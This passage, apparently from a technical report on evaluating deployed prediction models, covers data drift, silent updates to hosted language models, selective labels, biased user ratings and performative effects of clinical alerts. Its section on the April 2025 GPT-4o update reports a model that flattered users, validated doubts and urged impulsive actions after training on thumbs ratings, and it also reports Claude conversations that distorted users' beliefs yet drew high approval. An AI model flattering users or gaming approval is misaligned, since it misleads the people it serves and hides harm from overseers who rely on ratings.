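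Medical studies show a similar range. In *When Copying Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a model that forecasts changes in clinical assessments had an AUROC of 0.831 with a random split and 0.815 with a chronological one. Poddiakov, Kruzhilov and colleagues (2026), in *Breath-Dx*, found much larger drops of 0.05 to 0.12 for models that try to detect disease from breath samples. They collected the samples over only 13 weeks, but the gas sensors aged noticeably in that time. The patient groups also came in at different times, and all the tuberculosis patients came in the last two weeks, at a separate clinic. With a random split, a model could probably do well partly by recognising when a sample was taken. The test weeks were often earlier than the training weeks, so the drops measure the effect of separating the two periods, not specifically of predicting later data.

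Even within one dataset, the difference between a random split and a split by date can depend on the dates chosen. Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, tested three models that predict whether people will click on an advertisement, using 40 million ad views from ten days in 2014. Compared with training on the first five days and testing on the sixth, the random split overstated the AUROC by about 0.014. When Liu moved both periods one day later, the difference almost disappeared. Part of the first difference may be due to training size, because the random split had 20% more training data in that comparison but only 1% more in the second.

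For the simplest of the three models, a logistic regression, the random split understated the calibration error by about half in both comparisons. The ratios for the two neural networks varied too much between training runs to support a conclusion. Contrary to Liu's expectation, none of the models' calibration got steadily worse over the four days after training. A developer therefore can't measure the error on one later day and extrapolate from it at a constant rate.

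Drift matters more to someone choosing between models when the models lose different amounts, as they often do. On the coast guard data, a chronological split reversed the ranking of the two families of models. *TabReD* (2024) compared random and chronological splits of the same size and found that XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, lost some of its lead over neural networks when the test data came from a later period. *From Leakage to Fidelity* (2025) covers models that predict how far content will spread. Changing the split changed the best model on one dataset, but only the lower rankings on three others.

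Research on recommender systems still relies heavily on data splits that ignore dates. In *Time to Split*, Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues (2025) found that 77.3% of 75 recent papers used "leave-one-out", in which researchers hide each user's last action and train on nearly everything else. If one user's last purchase was in 2015, the model may have learned from what other users bought in 2018. Gusak and colleagues trained hundreds of model versions on eight datasets and compared leave-one-out with the chronological test they considered closest to real use. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) averaged 0.71, so the two methods ranked about one pair of versions in seven in the opposite order. But when they compared only the best version of each model, leave-one-out gave rankings close to those of the chronological test.

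A chronological split is therefore usually the better choice, but it can only reveal drift that happened before the records end. A test on records from 2024 cannot include the effect of a laboratory machine that the hospital buys in 2026. Testing with several cut-off dates, as Liu did, at least shows how much the result has varied. If all the records come from a research warehouse, the test also misses pipeline shift, which Ötles and colleagues separated from the effect of time at Michigan.

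### Four clinical systems after deployment

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of what happens after deployment. It follows four AI systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which each made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions. Kopanitsa excluded any system whose developers retrained it or changed its alert threshold during the study, so the models stayed the same.

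The study tracked AUROC and the *calibration slope*. To get the slope, evaluators fit a line that relates the predicted probability *p* to the actual outcomes on the log-odds scale:

$$\log\frac{P(Y=1)}{1-P(Y=1)} = a + b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A perfectly calibrated model has an intercept *a* of 0 and a slope *b* of 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with too large a gap between high and low predicted risks.

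| System | AUROC: validation → first 6 months → later | Calibration slope: validation → first 6 months → later |
|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration on the ward | 0.82 → 0.81 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.88 → 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 → 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.86 → 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 → 0.83 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.93 → 0.85 |
| D: bad outcome within 30 days of a scan | 0.86 → 0.83 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.95 → 0.89 |

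System A is a deterioration alert similar to those in earlier sections. In its first six months, the AUROC fell by only 0.01, so a hospital monitoring only AUROC would have seen little cause for concern, even though the calibration slope had already fallen to 0.88. By the later period, the slope was 0.71 and the intercept was −0.36. If both figures describe the same fitted line, a predicted risk of 50% corresponded to an actual risk of about 41%, and a predicted risk of 5% to about 8%. Errors like these change how many patients cross an alert threshold and how far staff can trust the displayed risk.

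Label shift alone multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, which changes the intercept but leaves the slope at 1. The slopes fell, so something other than the frequency of the outcome must have changed.

Kopanitsa concludes that calibration deteriorates earlier and more consistently than discrimination. Systems A and B fit this pattern well, but System D does not. Its AUROC fell by 0.03 in the first six months, the largest early drop of the four systems, while the confidence interval for its calibration slope still included 1.

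To look for causes, Kopanitsa tested which other measurements varied with the calibration slope. In System A, missing inputs had the strongest association, with a standardised coefficient of −0.42, followed by late data at −0.35. The coefficient for changes in patient demographics was −0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Across all four systems, missing inputs had a clear association with the slope and demographics did not. In models that pooled the systems, operational measures such as missing and late data explained an extra 21% to 28% of the variation in slope, depending on which system Kopanitsa left out. Population measures explained an extra 5% to 7%.

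In Systems A and B, the inputs that increasingly went missing were mostly time-sensitive, including recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished staff notes. The patients may have changed little, but the model had less information about them.

A hospital can count missing and late inputs as soon as the model makes a prediction, but outcomes usually took one to three days to arrive for System A, up to two weeks for System B, and two to eight weeks for System C. Missing and late data increased before calibration worsened or at about the same time. These counts could therefore give an early hint of trouble, although turning them into reliable alarms is a separate problem.

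All four systems in the study belonged to one organisation, and Kopanitsa anonymised them, so outsiders cannot check whether a particular software update explains the results. The associations also don't establish causes. Monthly measurements gave only about two dozen data points per system, and any two things that both worsen over two years will be correlated. The pooled models included a term for time, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

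Pipeline shift may also have contributed to the fall between validation and the first six months, since the move to live data happened at the same time. Staff were acting on the scores too, so any deteriorations they prevented would have made System A's predictions look too high. Kopanitsa acknowledges this possibility but does not model it.

Smaller studies suggest that decay like this is common but not inevitable. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* describes a model that its developers applied without changes to 152 later patients. The AUROC was still 0.88, but the calibration slope was only 0.58. Neither the outcome rate nor the six inputs had changed significantly, so the relation between the inputs and the outcome may have drifted, or the model may have overfitted its original data. In *A multidomain early warning model for 12-month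 adverse outcomes in older adults*, by contrast, the AUROC was 0.826 on a random split and 0.819 on a later group of 172 patients, and the calibration slope went from 0.98 to 0.94. With so few patients, that study could have missed a drop as large as the one System A had in its first six months.

### Repeating the test at each hospital

If a model's performance depends on the place and the year, a good result at one hospital doesn't show whether the model will work at another. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, argue for replacing external validation as the standard test with *recurring local validation*, in which each hospital validates the model on its own patients before deployment and repeatedly for as long as it stays in use.

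A hospital would start with its own historical records, then do a silent run and use the data from that run to adjust the model. After deployment, it would keep testing the model and retrain it when necessary. Software companies already do this routinely with their own models.

Youssef and colleagues point out that researchers often choose external datasets for their availability rather than their similarity to the hospitals that will use the model. They also question whether a clinical model should work equally well everywhere. Many models use inputs that reflect how a hospital operates, such as which tests its doctors order. They would want to know how a model that predicts readmissions could perform equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

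Their argument against treating one external test as proof of safety is strong, and Kopanitsa's results support it, since the performance of those four systems declined within the organisation that had validated them. The case for dropping external validation altogether is weaker, because some flaws don't show up at the original hospital. Kopanitsa cites a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise features of particular hospitals instead of features of the disease. It could have done well for years in repeated tests at the hospital where it was trained, because the shortcut worked there. External results also help a hospital decide which products are worth a local trial.

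Many hospitals are also too small to measure a modest decline. Suppose a hospital tests a model every quarter on 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have the outcome. If the true AUROC is 0.80, the margin of error is about 0.075 either way, by a standard approximation. The hospital could easily miss a fall to 0.75, like the one in System B, or could see a fall that had not happened. Pooling results from several hospitals would help.

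Retraining or adjusting a model on data from a short recent period can also make it worse. Liu tried correcting the ad models' probabilities using the latest six hours of data, and calibration got worse in about a third of cases. With twelve hours of data, this happened much less often. The improvement came mainly from covering a longer period, since a 5% sample of the twelve-hour data did nearly as well as the full set. A few hours can be unrepresentative no matter how many records they contain. A hospital that recalibrated its alert after one unusual month might have the same problem.

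### When the provider changes the model

Kopanitsa could at least be sure that the four models had not changed. Companies that build a chat assistant on another firm's hosted language model often can't be sure of this, because the provider can alter the model while customers keep sending requests to the same name and address. The system that answers users, *f*, might then become a different function even if the users and their questions stay the same.

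*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses the term "silent update" for a change that materially affects what users see but that the provider does not publicly disclose. A provider might alter the model's weights through further training, or compress them to save money. It might also change only the software around the model, such as the safety filters, the rules that route requests to different models, or the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text. In three incidents in 2025, users of the social network X got a version of xAI's assistant Grok with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a faulty update.

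A customer who relies on a model's name can miss changes to the model, even when they are announced. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed available from May 2024 onwards, but DeepSeek changed the model behind it across ten documented releases in 19 months. A test result for "deepseek-chat" therefore means little without a date.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues looked for unannounced changes to hosted models from the outside. They sent the single letter "x" to 189 models every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities each model gave to its most likely first words or word fragments. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages from successive 24-hour periods and counted only large, sudden jumps. They found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per model per year. All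 but three involved models whose weights are public, which customers might expect to be the most stable. They found none in the 19 OpenAI models they tracked.

In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of additional training, so some of the 37 changes may have made no practical difference. It also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, or an improvement from a decline. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. The rate may not apply to hosted models in general, because the method works only if the provider reveals these probabilities, and providers did so for only 23% of the models the team could reach on a large marketplace.

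Customers can partly protect themselves by requesting a dated version, or *snapshot*, that the provider promises not to change. Abraham and Bucknall found that five of nine major providers documented such an option, but none of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one in the published safety evaluation. Such verification is technically possible for some models. The hosting company Replicate, for example, identifies each version by a code computed from its contents, so any change produces a different code. None of the seven providers that run both a chatbot and a developer service disclosed which snapshot the chatbot was using, so results from testing the developer service may not apply to the chatbot.

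*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that customers treat a model update like any other software update, by running their own tests first and blocking the new version if it fails. This works only for updates that the customer can refuse. If the provider changes the system silently, the customer can only rerun the tests on a schedule and find out afterwards. A fixed set of stored questions works well for this because the questions and grading stay the same. If the score moves by more than the usual variation between runs, the system has probably changed.

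## Which outcomes does a live system fail to record?

All the tests described so far compare a system's outputs with known outcomes, but in live use many outcomes stay unknown, often because of a decision someone made about the case. If a judge refuses a defendant bail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have returned to court. A bank sees repayments only from the people it lent to. A hospital may find out whether a patient has cancer only if a doctor orders a biopsy. When a decision or a user's choice determines which cases have recorded outcomes, researchers call those outcomes *selective labels*.

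D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem as a graduate student consulting for a company that made very small loans. The company wanted to test a model on past decisions by its human loan officers. If an officer had approved someone the model would have refused, the repayment record showed which decision was right. If an officer had refused someone the model would have approved, there was no loan, so there was no repayment record. The company could check whether the model would avoid bad loans, but not whether it could safely lend to more people.

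A label can be missing because nobody checked the outcome or because the outcome never occurred. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) also draws this distinction. A tumour is there whether or not a doctor takes a biopsy, so a hospital can later test some of the patients it skipped. But when a lender refuses an applicant, there is no repayment history for that loan to look up.

In some medical settings, most labels are missing. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines models that predict whether patients will recover after a cardiac arrest. Of 2,497 patients, 1,429 had no usable outcome because doctors had withdrawn or limited life support, or because the patients had died of another problem, such as organ failure. Their deaths don't show whether they would have recovered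 with continued treatment. For each of these patients, the researchers used estimates from three to five experts. Models with similar AUROCs on the patients with known outcomes could give the other patients very different probabilities of recovery. The experts may be wrong, so their estimates can't establish which model is best, but testing only on known outcomes would have missed the disagreement between models.

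Write *D* = 1 for a decision that reveals the outcome. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that the labelled cases only provide evidence about the first of these two quantities, while users of the model usually need the second:

$$P(Y\mid X, D=1) \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(Y\mid X)$$

The model itself can also make the decision. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses a lender that accepts everyone who scores above a threshold and observes outcomes only for them. The lender's future test data therefore contain no one whom the current model would reject.

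### A screening model that seems to find almost everything

Suppose a hospital runs a screening model on 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 have a disease. The model flags 1,000 patients and is right about 600 of them, so it misses 400 cases among the 9,000 patients it doesn't flag. Doctors test everyone the model flags, plus a random 5% of the others. Those 450 extra tests reveal 20 of the 400 missed cases.

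*Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags. Someone who counts only confirmed cases will calculate it as 600 out of 620, or 97%. Medical statisticians call this error *verification bias*. To correct it, the hospital can count each tested patient from the unflagged group 20 times, because it tested one in 20 of them:

$$\text{naive: } \frac{600}{600+20} \approx 97\% \qquad\qquad \text{weighted: } \frac{600}{600+20\times 20} = 60\%$$

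The share of flags that are correct, also 60% here, needs no correction because doctors tested every flagged patient. A hospital could therefore measure false alarms accurately and still badly misjudge how many cases it missed.

The corrected figure is uncertain because it depends on the few missed cases that the tests found. By chance, the 450 tests could easily have found 12 missed cases or 28, giving an estimated sensitivity of 71% or 52% respectively. Both estimates are still much closer to the truth than 97%.

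### Weighting works if the records contain the reason for the check

A weight of 20 is correct for everyone only because the patients to test were chosen at random. Doctors normally test the patients who worry them. Suppose they test 20% of unflagged patients with a cough and 2% of those without one.

| Unflagged patients | Number | Missed cases | Tested | Misses found | Weight | Estimated misses |
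|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a cough | 1,000 | 300 | 200 | 60 | 5 | 300 |
| Without a cough | 8,000 | 100 | 160 | 2 | 50 | 100 |

With a separate weight for each group, the estimate is again 400 missed cases and a sensitivity of 60%. This is *inverse-probability weighting*. If *e*(*x*) is the probability that doctors test a patient with recorded features *x*, then each tested patient counts 1/*e*(*x*) times:

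$$\widehat{\text{misses}} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{tested}} \frac{y_i}{e(x_i)}, \qquad e(x) = P(\text{tested}\mid x)$$

Now suppose the doctors noticed the coughs but didn't write them down. An analyst would know only that 360 of the 9,000 unflagged patients had a test, and would give each tested patient a weight of 25. The 62 cases found would become 1,550 estimated misses, and the estimated sensitivity would be 28%. Weighting fails here because the reason for testing is related to the disease but absent from the data. Statisticians call such outcomes *missing not at random*. Collecting more records of the same kind would not correct the estimate.

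Weighting also requires every kind of patient to have some chance of being tested. If doctors never tested anyone without a cough, weighting could not recover the 100 cases in that group, and the estimate would be 67%. If the chance is very small, a single case can change the estimate a lot. In the table, one more case found among patients without a cough would add 50 to the estimated misses.

De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that this requirement rarely holds for selective labels, because people make some decisions the same way every time. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so there are no records of how they would behave if released. The researchers propose treating the experts' decision as the label when experts almost always agree. They tried this on data from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania,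 using the first call about each of 47,305 children. Staff there learn about later outcomes only for the calls they investigate. The method did not change the overall results, probably because staff were rarely confident enough to dismiss a call.

With artificial labels, a model trained only on investigated calls generalised badly to calls that staff would confidently have dismissed, and testing it only on the labelled calls did not reveal the problem. The remedy depends on the experts being right when they agree, because any prejudice they share becomes part of the labels treated as correct.

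Lenders have long filled in missing outcomes for rejected applicants, a practice called *reject inference*. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, warn that testing only on approved loans can be highly misleading, especially about fairness between groups. But their method, which extrapolates to rejected applicants, assumes that the recorded features explain who got a loan. That assumption would fail if, for example, loan officers had reacted to something unrecorded in an interview. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) adds that a model can do much worse for a group whose labels are systematically missing, even when little seems to have changed in the group's labelled cases.

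### When the reasons are not in the records

Evaluators can sometimes compensate for unrecorded reasons by comparing decision-makers. If a court assigns cases to judges at random, a strict and a lenient judge see similar defendants, and the lenient judge's cases include outcomes that the strict judge's don't. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) introduced a method called *contraction* that uses this comparison.

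In an invented example, two judges each get 1,000 defendants at random. The lenient judge releases 900, and 180 of them fail to return to court. The strict judge releases 700, and 105 fail to return. To test an algorithm, evaluators start with the 900 defendants the lenient judge released and remove the 200 the algorithm rates as riskiest. They know what happened to each of the remaining 700. If fewer than 105 of them failed to return, the algorithm has outperformed the strict judge at the same release rate.

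The comparison needs random assignment, and it cannot test release rates above the lenient judge's 90%. It also leaves out the 100 defendants whom the lenient judge detained. The algorithm might have released some of them, and nobody knows how they would have behaved.

Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, examine what differences between judges can establish in general. They treat the assigned judge, *Z*, as an *instrumental variable*: something that affects the decision but is unrelated to the defendant's own risk. Under an extra assumption, they recover the true outcome rate among people with recorded features *X*, including those who were never released:

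$$P(Y=1\mid X) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(DY,\,Z\mid X)}{\mathrm{Cov}(D,\,Z\mid X)}$$

With only two judges, this ratio is the number of extra failures divided by the number of extra releases. In the bail example, the lenient judge released 200 more people and had 75 more failures, which gives 37.5%. The extra assumption is roughly that unrecorded features that make someone riskier don't also change how much the choice of judge affects that person's chance of release.

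That is often doubtful, and in this example it must be false if all the defendants look the same on paper. A rate of 37.5% would mean 375 failures per 1,000 defendants, but even if all 100 people the lenient judge detained would have failed to return, the total would be only 280. The likely explanation is that both judges released the safest people first, so the 200 extra releases were riskier than average. Chen and colleagues consider the conditions for an exact answer too strong and calculate a range instead.

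Reporting a range, or *bounds*, requires the fewest assumptions. Evaluators calculate the result twice, first as if every missing outcome were bad and then as if every one were good. In the screening example, with no tests of unflagged patients, the number of missed cases could be anywhere from 0 to 9,000, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from 6% to 100%. Bounds are more useful when few outcomes are missing. Suppose that in every 100 applicants, a lending model would approve 8 whom loan officers refused. If all 8 would default, the model makes 8 more mistakes on them than the officers did. If all 8 would repay, it makes 8 fewer. For every other applicant, either the two decisions are the same or the officers approved the loan and there is a repayment record. The difference in total mistakes between the model and the officers is therefore known to within a range 16 mistakes wide per 100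 applicants, counting both kinds of mistake equally.

Ben-Michael and other researchers, whose work D'Amour explains, narrow this range by using a trial that randomly gives some decision-makers AI advice and others none, and combining the outcomes that the two groups reveal. The same trial can also show exactly whether the advice improves people's decisions. Nobody can count the good borrowers whom officers refused, but random assignment makes the total number of good borrowers about equal in the two groups. If officers with advice lend to 30 more good borrowers per 1,000 applicants, they must also refuse about 30 fewer. This holds as long as a borrower's behaviour depends on getting the loan and not on how the officer decided.

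Randomly checking cases that would otherwise go unlabelled requires no theory about why people made their decisions, as long as the checks are accurate. This is easiest when the thing to be labelled already exists, such as a tumour or a chat reply that a reviewer can grade. It is harder in lending, where the lender has to grant some loans that it expects to lose money on, and in court, where a judge could hardly release people considered dangerous just to collect data.

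Evaluators can reduce the cost of checking by sampling some kinds of cases more often than others, provided they record each case's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly. *Demystifying Prediction-Powered Inference* describes methods that choose the most informative cases to label, which gives a more precise estimate from the same number of labels. *Hidden Tails* (2026), which derives bounds on a model's worst losses, ranks groups of unlabelled cases by how much checking them would narrow the bounds per unit of cost.

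### Who rates a chat assistant

With a chat assistant, users decide which cases get a label. Most products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but very few users click them. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 software developers who used a coding assistant inside Google over nine weeks. The developers were fairly regular users, with more than ten requests each, but they rated only about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%) and about 2% of conversations. People respond far more often when asked. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) reports 96 feedback forms for 111 conversations in a trial of a genomic analysis assistant where giving feedback was part of the procedure.

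The few conversations that users rate are probably unusual. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) covers 5,000 rated conversations with an assistant that guides people through recipes and home repairs. The ratings averaged 3.44 out of 5 but clustered at 1 and 5, which the paper attributes to people rating mainly after a very good or very bad experience. Some people may also use only the ends of any five-point scale. Users who completed a task gave an average of 4.17, compared with 3.05 for those who never started one. If people who give up early also tend to leave without rating, the overall average is higher than it would be if everyone rated.

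Nobody can tell from the ratings alone how large such a bias is. Suppose 800 of 1,000 conversations go well, 1% of satisfied users rate, and 5% of dissatisfied users do. The company gets 8 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 44% for an assistant that satisfied 80% of its users. It would get the same 18 ratings if only 444 conversations had gone well and everyone had been equally likely to rate. In general, if *q* is the true share of good conversations and *r* the rating rate in each group:

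$$\text{observed approval} = \frac{q\,r_{good}}{q\,r_{good} + (1-q)\,r_{bad}}$$

The company knows how many thumbs of each kind it received, which gives it two numbers from which to work out three unknowns.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tested possible corrections in a simulation. They took 10,232 AI replies and simulated users who rated some of them. They treated GPT-4's scores as the truth, and by those scores 62.5% of the replies were good. When only the topic affected who rated, weighting by topic came within 0.2 percentage points of the true figure. When dissatisfied users were also up to ten times as likely to rate, the raw approval rate was 26%, and weighting raised it only to 38%. Weighting could not fully correct the bias because the log records the topic but not the user's dissatisfaction.

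Their own method adds an assumption that dissatisfied users are typically a few times as likely to rate as satisfied ones. It estimated 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. But when the simulation contained no such tendency, the method was off by 12.5 points, while the raw approval rate was off by only 2.5. A company would need outside evidence about its users to know which situation it was in, which it could get by having reviewers grade a random sample of conversations.

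Another approach is to infer satisfaction from what users type next. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of developers' follow-up messages. It found a positive or negative tone in about 8% of turns (7% negative and 1% positive), more than 13 times as many as had a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. The model was right on 75% of a sample that the researchers labelled by hand. In about a third of conversations, the user asked one question and left, so there was no follow-up message to classify. Some of those users had their answer, and others had presumably given up.

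### Approval and correctness

Even if every user rated every reply, the ratings would measure approval rather than correctness. Nam and colleagues note that a developer may be frustrated by a correct answer or satisfied with one that contains a subtle error. Users often can't judge a reply well, since many ask because they don't know the answer. Their feedback also depends on how a company asks for it. *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) found that people were much more lenient when they gave a score than when they answered interview questions about the same experience, and that the scores and interview answers were only weakly correlated.

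Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give evidence in *Who's in Charge?* that users can approve of worse replies more often than better ones. They used an automated classifier to find conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that risked distorting the user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, including when they seemed to have adopted a false belief because of Claude. Approval was below average when there were signs, often including regret, that users had acted on Claude's advice or judgement.

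This finding is limited because the ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Users who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. The finding still shows that a developer can't count on thumbs-down ratings to reveal this kind of harm, because the users affected may not notice it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

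OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it started restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

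OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a release specifically tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

The only warning came from expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before release. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the update because users had responded well. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

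The update also used thumbs ratings as a new reward signal in training, which made the model more likely to write the kinds of replies users approve of. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Neither account gives figures for how much each change contributed.

A model trained to earn approval can be expected to do well on a test that partly counts approval, whether or not its replies are better for users. Random assignment made the A/B test a fair comparison of how much people liked the two versions, but not of how good their advice was. The offline tests could have provided a separate check, but only if they had included a test for sycophancy.

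User feedback had some use, since OpenAI lists it among the signals it was watching when it recognised the problem over the weekend. The company promised to add sycophancy tests and to block releases on the basis of expert impressions even when A/B results look good. It also planned an early testing phase for users who want to give direct feedback. These volunteers may give more detailed comments, but they are also a self-selected group.

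### Datasets built from incomplete logs

A test set built from old logs has these gaps too. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) compares two large public collections of chats. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where people compare models, and WildChat comes from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their conversations. The WildChat conversations are longer, with more complex instructions and fewer odd or poorly defined requests. A model could score differently on the two collections even if both were labeled perfectly, and neither set of users is a random sample of the people who use a commercial assistant.

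Rules about keeping data can also limit which conversations researchers can study. Anthropic deletes ordinary Claude conversations after a limited time but keeps rated ones for longer, so Sharma and colleagues had to use rated conversations to study change over a year. In more than 500,000 of them, the share with signs of potential harm rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The researchers could not tell whether conversations in general had changed or a different group of people had started rating. For example, if the model made fewer simple mistakes, fewer people would complain about them, and conversations about personal troubles would make up a larger share of the rated ones.

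Splitting such a dataset by date, or collecting more of it, does not remove the selection. If the hospital in the screening example stored records only for the 1,450 patients it had tested, a researcher who used the file years later would again calculate a sensitivity of about 97%. The researcher would need one more column, giving each patient's chance of having been tested, to recover the 60% figure.

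## How can a model be judged when acting on it changes the outcome?

A hospital that records every patient's outcome can still misjudge an alert that predicts deterioration, because when staff respond and prevent the deterioration, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records. This is an example of a *performative effect*, a change in outcomes caused by people acting on a model's output. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, use the term *confounding medical interventions* for treatments that clinicians give in response to a prediction and that prevent the predicted event. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, prefer "interfering medical interventions" because, strictly speaking, the prediction does not confound the relation between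 treatment and outcome.

Predictions about people have no performative effects in a silent run, because nobody acts on them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) is therefore too broad in claiming that these effects occur whenever a prediction concerns people.

### A correct alert that looks wrong

Suppose an alert flags 1,000 of a hospital's 10,000 patients. Without the alert, 40% of the flagged patients would deteriorate, and the model correctly gives them a risk of 40%. Staff respond by treating 80% of them, and treatment halves the risk. The observed rate is then:

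$$0.2\times 40\% + 0.8\times 20\% = 24\%$$

The alert has prevented 160 deteriorations, but an evaluator who compares the predicted 40% with the observed 24% would conclude that the model overpredicts. Other measures get worse too. Suppose 2% of the unflagged patients deteriorate with or without the alert.

| | Without the alert | With the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate (of 1,000) | 400 | 240 |
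| Unflagged patients who deteriorate (of 9,000) | 180 | 180 |
| Share of flagged patients who deteriorate | 40% | 24% |
| Share of deteriorations that the model flagged | 69% | 57% |

The model seems to miss more cases than before, even though it flags exactly the same patients.

A model appears less accurate when people respond more effectively to its warnings. Ansari and colleagues simulated this using a published model of deterioration on hospital wards, which had an AUROC of 0.86. They left its scores unchanged but relabelled some of the flagged, untreated patients as treated and removed some of those patients' bad outcomes. As the frequency and effectiveness of the added treatment approached 100%, the AUROC fell to 0.24. This was far below chance because most of the patients who still had bad outcomes had low scores.

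In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone and the blood pressure holds, the warning looks mistaken. A hospital that counted such warnings as errors might retrain or abandon an alert that was saving lives. The researchers add that clinicians may lose trust in the alert.

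The effects of acting on a model's predictions can also be hard to tell apart from drift. Successful treatment could explain why the ward alert that Kopanitsa tracked came to overestimate high risks, but not why it also came to underestimate low ones.

### A harmful model that stays accurate

Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for patients who are likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst forecasts, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond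 best to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now treating the wrong patients.

Suppose the hospital has 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive six months with radiotherapy and 20 survive without it. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 70 survive either way. When the hospital starts using the model, 20 more patients die within six months, but the AUROC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart, which makes survivors easier to predict.

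Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can harm patients without its AUROC falling after deployment, even under fairly simple conditions. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow growth. Before deployment, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same. The model does harm if it leads doctors to withdraw a treatment that was helping a group, or to start one that hurts it. If the predicted outcome is a good one, such as survival, and treatment never lowers anyone's chance of it, the AUROC cannot fall after deployment, however well the model predicted on the old records.

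Under these conditions, only one group's treatment changes, so a change in the AUROC shows whether that group's outcomes moved towards or away from the other group's. Whether a rise in the AUROC is good for patients depends on how doctors treated them before the model was used.

| What the model predicts and whom doctors then treat | Treated before | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival; patients with a good forecast | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
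| Survival; patients with a good forecast | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Heart attack; patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Heart attack; patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

A ward alert that prompts a new treatment belongs in the last row, so a falling AUROC would be a good sign. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table as a way to look for harm from a model that a hospital has already deployed without a proper trial, and they do not recommend it for evaluating new models. Even for a deployed model, the table could mislead, because doctors have usually been treating some patients and not others, and drift or pipeline shift can also lower the AUROC.

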